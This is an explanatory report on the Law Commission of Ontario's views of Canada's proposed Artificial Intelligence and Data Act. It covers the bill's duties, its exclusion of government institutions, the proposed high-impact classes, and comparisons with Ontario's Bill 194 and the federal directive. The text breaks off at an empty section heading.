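# The Law Commission of Ontario on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

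## The bill, the commission and what the commission published

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian government's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, tabled it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced federal privacy law for the private sector. AIDA would have required companies to assess whether their AI systems were "high-impact", reduce the risks of those that were, and publish a description of them. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so it died without becoming law.

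The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is a provincial law reform agency. It studies areas of law, consults the people they affect and advises governments on what to change, but it cannot change the law. It has its office at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto and gets its funding from the school, the Law Foundation of Ontario and the Law Society of Ontario. Since 2019 it has published many papers on AI, most of them about public sector topics such as benefit decisions, child protection, policing, bail and the courts.

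AIDA appeared to lie outside that work because it was a federal bill about companies and excluded federal government institutions. But governments also buy AI systems from private vendors, so rules for vendors can affect public agencies indirectly. On whether Canada needed a general statute, McPhail, Pratt and Singh (2025), in *AI and Systemic Oversight Mechanisms in Criminal Justice*, a paper the LCO published, quote the commission's 2021 position that lawsuits, best practices and piecemeal legislation cannot deal comprehensively with the legal risks of AI. In the Law Commission of Ontario's *National Sprint on Canada’s AI Strategy* (2025), a submission to the federal government, the commission added that many of the duties it wants for government systems should also bind private companies, because many of the risks are the same. When Ontario drafted its own AI bill in 2024, AIDA was one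 of the few Canadian texts available for comparison.

### What the bill would have required

The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes the bill's four parts. Part 1 contained a new Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Part 2 set up a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under that act. Part 3 was AIDA, and Part 4 dealt only with when the bill would take effect. The AI part was new, while the privacy parts revived an earlier bill, C-11, which had died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

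AIDA's text as tabled, which appears in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022), has 41 sections. Its two stated purposes were to set common requirements across Canada for international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, and to prohibit conduct with AI that may seriously harm individuals. The references to trade tie the bill to Parliament's constitutional power over trade and commerce. They also limit the bill's reach, because the regulatory duties in its first part fell only on people and firms active "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce".

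Within that limit, the bill applied broadly. It defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any technology that processes data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The technology could use machine learning, neural networks, genetic algorithms or "another technique". The bill covered firms that handled data about human activities to design, develop or use such a system. It also covered firms that designed or developed a system, made it available for use or managed its operations. Anyone who did any of these last things was "responsible" for the system.

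Under section 7, a company that sold résumé-screening software to employers in several provinces would have had to assess whether its product was a high-impact system. If it was not, the company would have had to record its reasons but would have had few other duties, unless it worked with anonymized data, for which section 6 had separate rules. If it was, the company would have had to take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of "harm" or "biased output", and to monitor whether people followed those measures and whether the measures worked. It would also have had to post a plain-language description on a public website, covering the software's intended use, the kinds of recommendation or prediction it made, and the steps taken against the risks. If use of the software caused material harm or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.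 An employer that managed the operation of the software would have had to publish its own description of how it actually used the software.

The bill defined the two terms that triggered mitigation, harm and biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to that person's property, or financial loss. Biased output meant content, or a decision, recommendation or prediction, that treated an individual adversely and without justification on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. The definition excluded measures whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's disadvantage. Both definitions focused on the individual, which later drew criticism.

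Much of the rest was missing, because each of the seven sections that contain these duties (sections 6 to 12) depended in some way on regulations that did not yet exist. Cabinet would have set the criteria for a high-impact system and decided what can justify a biased output, what counts as material harm and how a company should carry out its assessment. It would also have chosen the date on which AIDA took effect. The minister alone would have made the rules on record-keeping, the notice of harm and the timing of the published descriptions. Charland and colleagues point out that the bill never defines "serious harm", a phrase in its purpose clause.

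In a March 2023 speech reproduced on openparliament.ca, the Green MP Elizabeth May complained that the bill was tautological, because it defined a high-impact system as one that meets the criteria for a high-impact system and left the criteria for later. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked. Defenders of such drafting usually argue that AI changes faster than statutes can. McPhail and colleagues, responding to that argument in connection with Ontario's bill, say that making regulations is far less predictable and accountable than making laws, since the ministry decides how much to consult and disclose.

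A company reading AIDA in 2022 therefore could not have known whether it had to do anything beyond assessing its systems and keeping records. The exception was a few general offences near the end of the bill, which applied whether or not a system was high-impact. It was a crime to use personal information for AI knowing that someone had obtained it through an offence. It was also a crime to release a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then occurred. A third offence was releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, if the loss occurred. The minister was responsible for enforcing everything else and could appoint an AI and Data Commissioner from within the department to help.

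### From tabling to prorogation

Bill C-27 had its first reading on 16 June 2022, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022). Second reading, the debate on a bill's principle, took six sitting days between November 2022 and 24 April 2023. On the last day, the House voted twice, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent the bill to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. According to the summary of party positions in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the New Democratic Party (NDP) had asked for separate votes on the AI part, which is probably why the House voted twice.

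The industry committee held 34 meetings on the bill, from 26 September 2023 to 26 September 2024. At the first meeting, Champagne told members that the government was contemplating changes to both the privacy part and AIDA. Two days later the committee adopted a motion asking for the draft amendments. It received an overview on 3 October, and on 17 October members asked for the full wording of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AIDA amendments until their hearings reached that part. The AIDA wording came with a letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) dated 28 November 2023, more than seventeen months after the bill was tabled. Among other things, the amendments would have listed classes of high-impact system in the statute. Comments on AIDA after that date could refer to either the bill as tabled or the bill as the minister wanted to amend it, and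 it is not always obvious which one a critic meant.

Neither version reached report stage, let alone the Senate. AI Safety Gov Tracker, a website that follows AI legislation, reports that the committee paused its clause-by-clause review, the stage at which members vote on each provision, on 29 May 2024. The Parliament of Canada record lists three more meetings in September and none after that. In November the committee confirmed that the pause would last until at least February 2025. Parliament was prorogued before then, on 6 January 2025, when the bill had been with the committee for more than twenty months.

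Opinion on the bill fell into roughly three camps. Some wanted a law soon. On the day the bill was tabled, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce called the changes welcome but long overdue, as CTV News' *Privacy bill sets out rules on use of personal data, artificial intelligence* (2022) reported, though the Chamber was speaking of Bill C-27 as a whole. Others, including the minister after September 2023, wanted to keep the bill and repair it. A third camp, which included the Conservatives, wanted AIDA completely rewritten as a separate bill. Digital rights advocates stood somewhere between repair and replacement. Those in The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work* found the bill too narrow and its enforcement weak, and asked for significant changes and more public consultation. In its priority recommendations on AIDA, the digital rights group OpenMedia compared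 the bill with a federal promise to support Indigenous data sovereignty. Sookman (2024), a technology lawyer writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, fits none of the camps. He advised waiting and following the lead of trading partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom.

The *Bill C-27 summary* (2022) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that sponsored the bill, now carries an archive notice. After the bill died, the federal government returned to consultation, and in October 2025 it ran a thirty-day "national sprint" on a new AI strategy. The LCO's reply lists three Canadian initiatives on trustworthy AI: AIDA, Ontario's new act, and the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 internal policy that binds many federal departments. Of the three, only the Ontario act had become a statute.

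### The commission's documents

The LCO has commented on AIDA only in papers mainly about other subjects, and some of those papers carry more authority than others.

The LCO published *Accountable AI* in June 2022, the same month Champagne tabled Bill C-27. According to the LCO's project page, this final report covers AI in government benefit determinations, child protection, immigration and regulatory compliance, and how human rights law and administrative law need to adapt. It is the commission's own report and the main statement of its views on AI in civil and administrative justice. "Regulating AI: Issues and Choices", from 2024, is an article by the LCO's executive director, Nye Thomas. Its title is easy to confuse with that of *Regulating AI: Critical Issues and Choices*, the issue paper the LCO published in April 2021, before AIDA existed.

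On 13 May 2024 Ontario introduced its Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, better known as Bill 194, which received royal assent on 25 November. Its AI provisions, now in the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024, apply to public bodies, whereas AIDA was for companies. They allow the province to require public bodies to publish information about their AI systems, adopt an "accountability framework" and manage risk. *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* (Singh, 2024) reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, was concerned about a lack of transparency and of explicit independent oversight.

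The LCO commented on the bill twice, both times in its own name. Its *Submission to Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), dated 11 June, makes eleven recommendations, including a public registry of AI systems, mandatory impact assessments and explicit protection for human rights. The LCO writes there that AIDA, the European Union's AI Act, American rules and the federal directive had "established important benchmarks for public sector AI legislation and regulation". On 15 November the commission sent a provincial legislative committee a second paper with the same title, which included draft amendments. The second paper repeats the remark about benchmarks but adds the word "proposed" before AIDA's name. The bill received royal assent ten days later.

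The favourable comparison of AIDA with Ontario's Bill 194 is slightly odd, because one of the LCO's chief complaints about Bill 194 was that it left most of the important decisions to regulations, which Ontarians might have no chance to review. AIDA as tabled did the same. The comparison is still defensible, because AIDA at least wrote the duties to assess, mitigate, monitor, publish and notify into the statute, while Bill 194 required an accountability framework without specifying what it should contain. The minister's amendments would also have filled some of the gaps in AIDA, and McPhail and colleagues add "post amendments" in brackets when they credit Ottawa with a more substantive proposal than Ontario's. The LCO also accepts some delegation. Its October 2025 submission advises against a federal law that is too prescriptive or detailed, and says that principles and objectives belong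 in the statute while operational details can go elsewhere.

Also in November 2024, the LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission released a human rights impact assessment for AI, a step-by-step guide that helps organizations identify how a system might discriminate. It is meant for private as well as public organizations, so its audience overlaps with the companies that AIDA would have regulated. A backgrounder on the benefits and limits of such assessments followed in March 2025. *Ontario Law Commission releases paper on AI impact assessments and human rights* (Burns, 2025) covered its release. The two commissions are now revising the tool, according to the LCO's current project page.

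In its October 2025 submission, the LCO commented on AIDA in its own name after the bill had died, and was less favourable than in November 2024, when it had used the bill as a benchmark. The commission writes that AIDA "would have only applied to public sector AI systems indirectly", and groups it with the federal directive and Ontario's act as important but incomplete. The bill's text had not changed in between, so the LCO's purpose probably had. In 2024 it wanted to show what Ontario's bill lacked, some of which AIDA contained, but by 2025 it wanted a federal law governing the government's own systems, which AIDA was not meant to be.

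The paper by McPhail and colleagues, the fifth in a series on AI in criminal justice that the commission published in April 2025, contains by far the fullest discussion of AIDA under the LCO's imprint. It devotes a section to the bill and criticizes it under five headings. It also needs the most care in quotation, because its three authors come from outside the LCO: Brenda McPhail from the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner, Marcus Pratt from Legal Aid Ontario and Jagtaran Singh from the Ontario Human Rights Commission. Two of them do have ties to the LCO, as Pratt has sat on its advisory committees and Singh's employer is its partner on the impact assessment. Thomas and the LCO's counsel Ryan Fritsch edited the series.

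A disclaimer at the front of the paper says that the findings in the issue papers do not necessarily represent the views of the LCO, and that the findings in this paper do not necessarily represent the views of the issue paper authors. This leaves nobody clearly answerable for the text. The recommended citation names the Law Commission of Ontario as author, so a reader who follows it will attribute to the commission views that it has expressly not adopted. The paper's purpose also suggests that it should not be read as the commission's position. It was a consultation document whose sections ended with questions to the public, and the LCO's recommendations were to come in a later final report.

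Much of the section on AIDA summarizes what others had told the industry committee. The paper presents it as "a rough consensus" in the access to justice community, and the footnotes cite briefs from the Canadian Bar Association, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, Amnesty International and the lawyer Kate Robertson, among others. McPhail herself wrote one of the briefs, with Jane Bailey and Jacquelyn Burkell. Some of the argument appears to be original, including the passage on independent oversight, which cites only the bill. The paper also mistakenly describes Parliament as "currently" considering Bill C-27, three months after prorogation had ended the bill.

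The LCO probably did not put its views to the committee studying the bill, though only the committee's own register of briefs and witnesses could confirm this. The LCO's publications page lists submissions on Bill 194, consumer protection and police use of AI, but none on Bill C-27. Its current project page lists recent contributions to governments and does not mention the federal bill. These lists are incomplete, since the publications page omits the second Bill 194 submission and the one on the federal AI strategy. The footnotes in McPhail and colleagues' paper, which the LCO edited, are better evidence. They cite the LCO's submission on Bill 194 by name, but the footnotes on Bill C-27 cite many briefs to the industry committee and none from the LCO, which would be a strange omission if the LCO had submitted one.

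## Whether the Act would have covered government and police

AIDA would have imposed no duties on federal departments and probably very few on provincial or municipal bodies, because of section 3 of the bill and its limit to international and interprovincial trade. It would still have covered some of the AI systems that governments buy, because the companies selling them would have had duties under the bill.

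### Section 3 and the trade limit

Section 3 contained two exclusions. Under subsection 3(1), AIDA did not apply "with respect to a government institution" as defined in the Privacy Act, which governs how federal bodies handle personal information. That definition covers ordinary federal departments as well as bodies such as the Immigration and Refugee Board and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The exclusion depended on who was acting, so a department had no duties under AIDA, but a company that sold it software did.

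Subsection 3(2) excluded any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the defence minister or the head of either of two intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment. On its face, this exclusion extended to private firms. A contractor building an image-recognition system under the defence minister's direction would have had no duties under the Act for that system, but would have had them for a similar product sold to a shipping company. Cabinet could also have extended the exclusion by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, to anyone else responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency, such as a provincial minister.

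McPhail and colleagues combine the two exclusions in a single sentence, which a reader could take to mean that AIDA exempted only institutions controlled by the defence and intelligence chiefs. But subsection 3(1) exempted nearly the whole federal government, so they inadvertently understate their case.

Provincial ministries, city police, hospitals and provincial courts fell outside the regulatory duties because those duties applied only in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce, not because section 3 excluded them. A police service that searches its own collection of photographs is not engaged in such trade. A provincial agency that developed a system and licensed it to agencies in other provinces might have come within the bill. However, the heading above the regulatory duties refers to "the Private Sector", and Charland and colleagues describe AIDA as limited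 to that sector.

The bill's limit to international and interprovincial trade did not apply to its general offences, so in principle a city police service could have committed the offence involving illegally obtained personal information. The RCMP could not have, because section 3 exempted federal institutions from the whole act.

The minister's amendments of November 2023 left section 3 unchanged. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023) merged the amendments into the bill for the law firm Deeth Williams Wall in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, where both exclusions appear as tabled. The amendments did add a section 5.1, which changed how the duties were limited to trade. In the bill as tabled, the duties would have applied to firms that designed or developed a system in the course of trade. Under section 5.1, they would have applied only once someone made a system available, or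 put it to use, in the course of trade.

### The case against separating public from private

McPhail and colleagues argue that police, courts and tribunals can take away a person's liberty or refuse a person refuge, and that few companies have comparable power. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry acknowledged this in his letter to the committee, which describes the "coercive authority" of courts and administrative decision-makers. Public bodies also buy many of their AI systems from private firms. A law that binds only those firms does not regulate how officials use the systems to make decisions about people.

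In a brief that the paper cites, the Canadian Bar Association warned of a real risk that human rights violations caused by the state's use of AI would go "unchecked", and gave refugee determinations as an example. It said people would have to rely on judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government decision was lawful, and that this oversight is difficult to obtain. A refugee claimant has to seek review after the decision and may not know that software played any part in it. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which makes these determinations, is a federal institution, so subsection 3(1) would have exempted it.

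The BC Civil Liberties Association argued more broadly that the boundary between commercial and state surveillance is now too "porous" for the law to regulate the two separately. Kate Robertson was concerned that police increasingly use data and technology from commercial sources, which a law confined to the private sector could not address.

How persuasive this is depends on how much a vendor's duties can accomplish, which varies with the type of harm. Some harms begin in the product. In its October 2025 submission, the Law Commission of Ontario quotes a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that most commercial facial recognition systems were biased and misidentified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. A vendor required to assess its product for biased output would probably have found a gap that large.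 Other harms come from how an agency behaves. In the same submission, the Commission calls the RCMP's use of the facial recognition company Clearview AI the best-known Canadian controversy over disclosure. Even if a vendor tests its software thoroughly, the public may never learn which police forces use it.

### Facial recognition sold to a police force

Suppose a company in British Columbia sells facial recognition software to a city police service in Ontario. Under the bill as tabled, the company would have been responsible for the system because it developed the software and sold it across a provincial border. The full duties described earlier for résumé-screening software would have applied only if the system met the high-impact criteria, which did not yet exist. The police service would have had none of these duties because it was investigating crime, not engaging in trade.

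The minister's amendments would have removed the doubt about whether the system was high-impact. One of the proposed classes covered the use of AI to assist a "peace officer", a term that in the Criminal Code includes prison and customs officers as well as police. Before its first sale, the company would have had to:

- assess the effects of the software's intended use and of any other reasonably foreseeable use;
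- put measures in place against the risks and test whether they worked;
- include whatever features for human oversight the regulations required;
- ensure that the software performed reliably, even in unusual conditions;
- write a manual and make it available to whoever ran the system.

These duties are more demanding than those in the bill as tabled, and according to the minister's letter, they were partly meant to give public sector users the information they need to use a system properly. But the police service would not have had to follow the manual. The amendments also moved some duties from the seller to the operator, meaning whoever manages the system's operations. The operator would have had to arrange human oversight, collect feedback from users, and stop the system and report to the AI and Data Commissioner if it caused serious harm. The company would have been the operator if it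 hosted the software and ran it for the police, but if the police ran it on their own computers, probably nobody would have had these duties.

The duty to publish a description of a high-impact system would also have moved to the operator. The bill as tabled required the seller to publish one even if it did not run the system. Under the amendments, such a seller would only have had to supply the manual, unless regulations required more. For software that police ran themselves, the amended bill could therefore have given the public less information than the original.

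A court would probably have read section 5.1 as the minister did, because the section had a separate paragraph on managing a system's operations, which required that the system be "used" in the course of trade. The letter also states that AIDA "does not regulate the use of AI systems by governments". However, the section also applied the duties to systems "made available" in the course of trade, and a lawyer could have argued that this covered everything done later with a system bought from another province.

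If the buyer were the RCMP, subsection 3(1) would have clearly exempted the force, but the company's duties would have been the same. If the buyer were the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, subsection 3(2) might also have exempted the company, at least for the copy under the director's control. Cabinet could have extended subsection 3(2) to other agencies by regulation, so coverage under the class for peace officers was less certain than it appeared.

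### A triage tool built inside a department

If programmers in the federal immigration department built a tool to sort visa applications into simple and complex files, AIDA as tabled would not have applied, because the department is a government institution. The amendments would not have changed this. They included a class for AI that a court or administrative body uses "in making a determination" about a party to proceedings, but the classes only defined which systems were high-impact and did not bring exempt institutions under the act. It is also doubtful that sorting files counts as making a determination, even if applicants in the complex pile wait much longer for an answer.

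If the department had bought the tool from a software company, the company would have had the same duties as the facial recognition vendor, provided that the tool was high-impact. The bill would have treated identical tools differently depending on who built them. A department that wanted to avoid the paperwork would have had a small reason to build its own tool.

McPhail and colleagues are cautious about the two classes. They write that the amendments "would seem to bring some AI tools" used in criminal justice into the bill's scope, and they call AIDA's relevance to law enforcement speculative. The worked examples support that caution, since the classes would have improved the tools police and courts could buy but would not have governed how they used them or what they built themselves.

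### Commercial data reaching the police

Robertson also objected to the privacy part of Bill C-27. Section 44 of the proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have let companies disclose personal information to government bodies for law enforcement without the person's knowledge or consent, once those bodies identified their "lawful authority". The provision came largely from the existing private sector privacy statute, and was contentious before and after *R. v. Spencer*, the 2014 Supreme Court case about police obtaining an internet subscriber's identity without a warrant. Robertson argued that the provision's drafters had traditional police work in mind, and that it could now supply data to policing algorithms.

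A second provision, subsection 18(3), was new and would have let a company collect or use personal information without consent for an activity in which it had a "legitimate interest". McPhail and colleagues worry that vendors would have used this exception to train AI tools for sale to police. As Charland and colleagues explain, the company's interest had to outweigh any potential adverse effect, so some harm was acceptable. McPhail and colleagues describe the test as stricter, allowing collection only where it would have no adverse effect. The company also had to assess and reduce the likely adverse effects in advance, a reasonable person had to expect the collection, and the company could not collect the information to influence the behaviour of the person it concerned.

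Robertson concluded that the bill gave commercially developed policing technology "a green or yellow light at best". McPhail and colleagues cite Barry Sookman's contrary view that other constraints would limit the collection of training data under the exception. Both provisions left much to interpretation, and anyone scraping public photographs would have had trouble showing that a reasonable person expected it. Even so, AIDA's own safeguard was weak. It made using illegally obtained personal information an offence only if someone had committed an offence in obtaining it, and the privacy act offences that Charland and colleagues list do not include simply collecting data without consent.

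These provisions lapsed with the rest of Bill C-27. The federal government returned to the subject in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), which had its first reading on 15 June 2026 and would enact a new privacy and consumer data statute. Parliament can therefore reconsider what companies may give to police.

### The replies, and the status of the Federal Directive

Part of the government's answer to the complaint about scope was constitutional. The provinces run their own ministries, municipalities and courts, and a statute based on the federal trade power is poorly suited to regulating how city police investigate. This is a good reason for leaving out provincial bodies, but leaving out federal ones was a choice. Parliament can legislate for its own departments, and it did so in the Privacy Act, the statute that section 3 used to define them. It could also have used its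 power over criminal law and procedure to set rules for AI in investigations and trials.

In the letter, the minister defends that choice by arguing that public institutions work in a different legal setting. They have stricter human rights obligations than companies, because the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds them directly, and the Federal Directive already governs their automated decisions. The Charter does constrain them, but courts usually apply it only after an institution has acted. McPhail and colleagues point out that litigation is costly, many precedents are narrow, and years can pass between the arrival of a technology and a court decision about it.

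The LCO replies that the directive "is a government directive, not legislation". It does not object to most of what the directive requires. In June 2024 it recommended that Ontario adopt the directive's disclosure rules, under which departments must announce in plain language that an automated system will help make a decision, and must give the people affected a meaningful explanation. The difficulty is enforcing these requirements when a department does not comply. The visa applicant in the example above might be entitled to an explanation under the directive, but the LCO notes in its October 2025 submission that an instrument that is not a statute or regulation creates no rights that individuals can enforce.

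The directive also leaves out systems in the criminal justice system, according to the LCO's June 2024 submission. The minister's letter mentions no such exception and describes AI systems used by federal institutions as subject to the directive. If the LCO is right, the RCMP's investigative use of facial recognition would have fallen outside both AIDA and the directive. The force has an internal programme for vetting new technologies, which the LCO considers a positive development, but that programme is also a policy rather than a law.

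### AIDA as a benchmark, and what the commission asked for next

The LCO used AIDA as a benchmark in June 2024 despite these exclusions, but in October 2025 it cited section 3 and said that the bill reached the public sector only "indirectly". The two statements are compatible if AIDA was a benchmark for the kinds of duty a law should contain, not for whom it should bind. The June submission uses the bill in roughly that way. It cites AIDA as an example of risk-based regulation, but when it discusses police and courts, it compares Ontario's bill with the federal directive and the EU's AI Act, not with AIDA. Still, a bill that exempted the federal public sector was an odd benchmark for public sector law. The later wording is more accurate, although even "indirectly" overstates the bill's reach over tools that departments build themselves.

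In its October 2025 submission, the LCO first recommended a comprehensive statute for AI systems in the federal public sector, which could then serve as a model for private sector rules. This reversed AIDA's approach of regulating companies first. The LCO's second recommendation was that the federal government address AI in criminal justice, including systems used by police and criminal courts. It argued that AI had spread fastest and most widely in this sector, and that Ottawa is constitutionally responsible for criminal law. It pointed out that most Canadian police services could adopt facial recognition or predictive policing without telling the public, and that no federal or provincial law required anyone to assess how such systems affect Charter rights.

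The commission did not propose specific criminal justice provisions at that stage because it expected to publish its final report on the subject in spring 2026. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview*, the report came out in October 2026 with 29 recommendations. Most concern Ontario, including provincial legislation to set baseline requirements for AI in criminal justice, a public registry and a dedicated supervisory body. The proposed rules on AI evidence would need action by both the federal and provincial governments. An Ontario statute could govern the city police service in the facial recognition example, which AIDA would not have covered. It would have much less power over the RCMP, so regulating that force would still require the federal legislation that the LCO requested in 2025.

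## Which systems counted as high-impact

A vendor's duties under AIDA depended mostly on whether its product was a "high-impact system". The bill as tabled defined this only as an AI system that met "the criteria for a high-impact system", which cabinet was to set later by regulation. Elizabeth May complained about this circular wording in a speech available on openparliament.ca. The bill died before cabinet could make those regulations.

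### From unwritten criteria to seven classes

In 2023 the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which described the bill's framework as a "first step", proposed several factors for deciding which systems were high-impact. According to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Bill C-27*, they included possible harm to health and safety, effects on human rights, the severity of the harm, the scale of use, and how far people could opt out. The law firm AHBL, explaining the bill, noted that nobody yet knew the criteria and turned to the companion document instead. But the document did not bind cabinet, and its factors can conflict. For example, a résumé-screening tool with three customers might seriously harm a few people even though its scale of use was small.

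In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed a different method. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a schedule to the act. The schedule listed seven:

1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and termination;
2. decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, their type or cost, and who gets them first;
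3. processing biometric information to identify people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, except for uses that make a product a medical device;
6. determinations by a court or administrative body about a party to its proceedings;
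7. helping peace officers carry out their law enforcement duties.

The minister linked the employment and services classes to the Canadian Human Rights Act and to a long history of discrimination in both fields. He included content moderation because of its cumulative effects on society, even when a biased system does not immediately harm anyone's health or livelihood. He left out medical devices because Health Canada already assesses them before sale.

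Most companies could have checked whether their product was on this list without estimating any risk. Products with many uses were harder to classify. If an employer used a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot's maker could say it had never intended that use. The minister expected many such makers to take measures to prevent high-impact uses.

The list could also have changed without a vote in Parliament. Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, had already criticized the minister's October outline of the amendments on this ground, writing that it "does little to alleviate this structural defect in AIDA". The full text partly supports his criticism, because Parliament would have voted on the first seven classes, but cabinet could then have added, altered or deleted classes by regulation. Cabinet would first have had to consider how severe and extensive the adverse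 impacts might be, the social and economic circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. These factors overlap with those in the companion document but omit whether people can opt out, which matters for public services because someone who needs a government benefit usually cannot get it elsewhere.

### Complaints about the classes

Industry objected to the new list. *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), a brief dated 1 March 2024 that appears to come from the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, expressed "broad concerns with the definition of high-impact" and objected in particular to the word "services".

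The schedule did not define "services". A food delivery app that decides whose order goes out first is prioritizing services to individuals, so on a plain reading it would have been in the same class as software that decides who gets a mortgage. The minister answered that duties would scale with risk, and that a low-risk use within a class would need very little mitigation. That helps, but the delivery company would still have had to test its safeguards, arrange human oversight, publish a description and maintain a written accountability framework.

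AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit, proposed a four-tier scheme. More tiers could have addressed part of the industry complaint, because delivery software could have gone into a tier with lighter requirements. They would also have brought AIDA closer to what the LCO was recommending for Ontario.

### Two levels or four

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) set out its views on classification in a submission about another bill. *Bill 194* (June 2024) advised the Ontario government on how to sort public sector AI systems by risk. The LCO agreed in principle with risk-based regulation, which imposes heavier duties as the expected harm grows. It described AIDA in passing as having "two levels of risk: high and low", and later wrote that it "rejects simple or binary high/low risk classifications". The commission did not connect the two statements, so any criticism of AIDA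 here is an inference, though an easy one to draw.

The commission preferred the Federal Directive. Under the directive, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). Some duties apply at every level, such as validating data quality, consulting government lawyers and telling people how to challenge a decision. At Levels III and IV, the department must also publish a plain-language account of how the system works, the results of any reviews or audits, and a description of the training data. The commission said that the levels appeared sound and that experience would show whether four was the right number.

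Besides raising concerns about the number of levels, the LCO wanted the province to set the risk criteria, so that agencies could not invent their own. It also wanted agencies to publish and regularly update their risk assessments. It warned that an agency might otherwise understate a system's risk, deliberately or by accident, and escape the heavier rules.

The LCO's description of "two levels" was fair for the bill as tabled, which separated high-impact systems from everything else. It was less accurate for the amended version, which the minister had published more than six months before the LCO's submission. The amendments created a separate category for general-purpose systems, which are designed for use in many fields, and gave them their own duties. The maker of such a system would have had to hire a qualified third party to check its compliance, which the amendments did not expressly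 require for high-impact systems. The amendments also allowed regulations to treat different categories of system differently. The LCO cited the companion document, not the amendments, for its description.

Both versions of AIDA fell short of the LCO's advice on publishing risk assessments. Under the bill as tabled, a company that decided its system was not high-impact had to record its reasons but did not have to publish them. The amendments would have removed that duty and let the AI and Data Commissioner order the company to hand over its assessment. The Commissioner would then have had to tell the company, with reasons, whether the assessment was right, but would not have had to tell anyone else. The amended bill also had few baseline duties. For most systems outside the high-impact and general-purpose categories, the main one was to tell people that they were communicating with an AI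 system if they might otherwise mistake it for a person.

Toronto's experience suggests that publishing risk ratings matters more than the number of risk levels. McPhail and colleagues describe the Toronto Police Services Board's AI policy, which has five levels, from minimal to extreme. By January 2024 the police had classified five systems. They rated facial recognition on their mugshot database as high-risk, and a fingerprint system, two licence plate readers and a video search tool as low-risk. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, disputed all four low ratings because the police might use these tools to help identify people. The policy lists identifying people for arrest, detention or questioning as an example of high risk. Having five levels did not prevent the dispute, but Kosseim could challenge the ratings because the police had reported them to the board.

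### A tool that scores benefit applications

Suppose that software scores applications for a housing benefit from 0 to 100, and caseworkers refuse most applicants who score below 40. Who runs the software would affect whether AIDA applied at all, but that question can be set aside to compare how each scheme would classify the software.

The criteria for high-impact systems did not exist when the bill was tabled, so the bill does not settle whether a system used in a housing benefit programme would qualify. The factors in the companion document suggest that it would, since losing a housing benefit can have severe consequences, the programme may cover thousands of people, and applicants cannot realistically opt out.

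The tool would probably have been high-impact under the seven classes, as a system used to decide whether to provide services. The minister tied this class to protection against discrimination, which favours a broad reading, though a vendor might have argued that a cash payment is not a service. The class also covered any use "in matters relating to" such a decision, so it would not have mattered that a caseworker had the final say.

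The department would have to complete the questionnaire to determine the level, because the directive does not assign levels by subject. A score that leads to refusals would presumably rate higher than one that only flags missing documents. The directive's rules on notice and explanations would apply at any level.

The European Union's AI Act has four tiers, which the Law Commission of Ontario summarizes as unacceptable risk, high risk, limited or transparency risk, and minimum risk. The act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk. Access to essential services is one of its high-risk areas, so the benefits tool would be high-risk and subject to rules including those on data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. A version that rated applicants on their social behaviour and led to unfair or disproportionate treatment could fall under the act's ban on social scoring.

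The amended AIDA and the EU act therefore classify the ordinary version of the tool in much the same way, and a two-level scheme with a good list handles it well enough. The LCO's objection to having only two levels is stronger for minor tools. McPhail and colleagues ask about software that helps people without lawyers, tests testimony or drafts pleadings. A mistake by any of these could influence a judge or jury, but it is unclear whether they would count as high-impact. If they did not, AIDA would have required almost nothing of them.

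The LCO also recommended that Ontario strongly consider designating certain uses as high-risk in advance, including benefit decisions, housing, education, child protection and tax. The list ends with any "government decision that impacts an individual". If Ontario adopted that item as written, most of the systems that matter to individuals would start in the high-risk group, and the lower levels would be used much less.

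### Why a risk score does not settle a rights question

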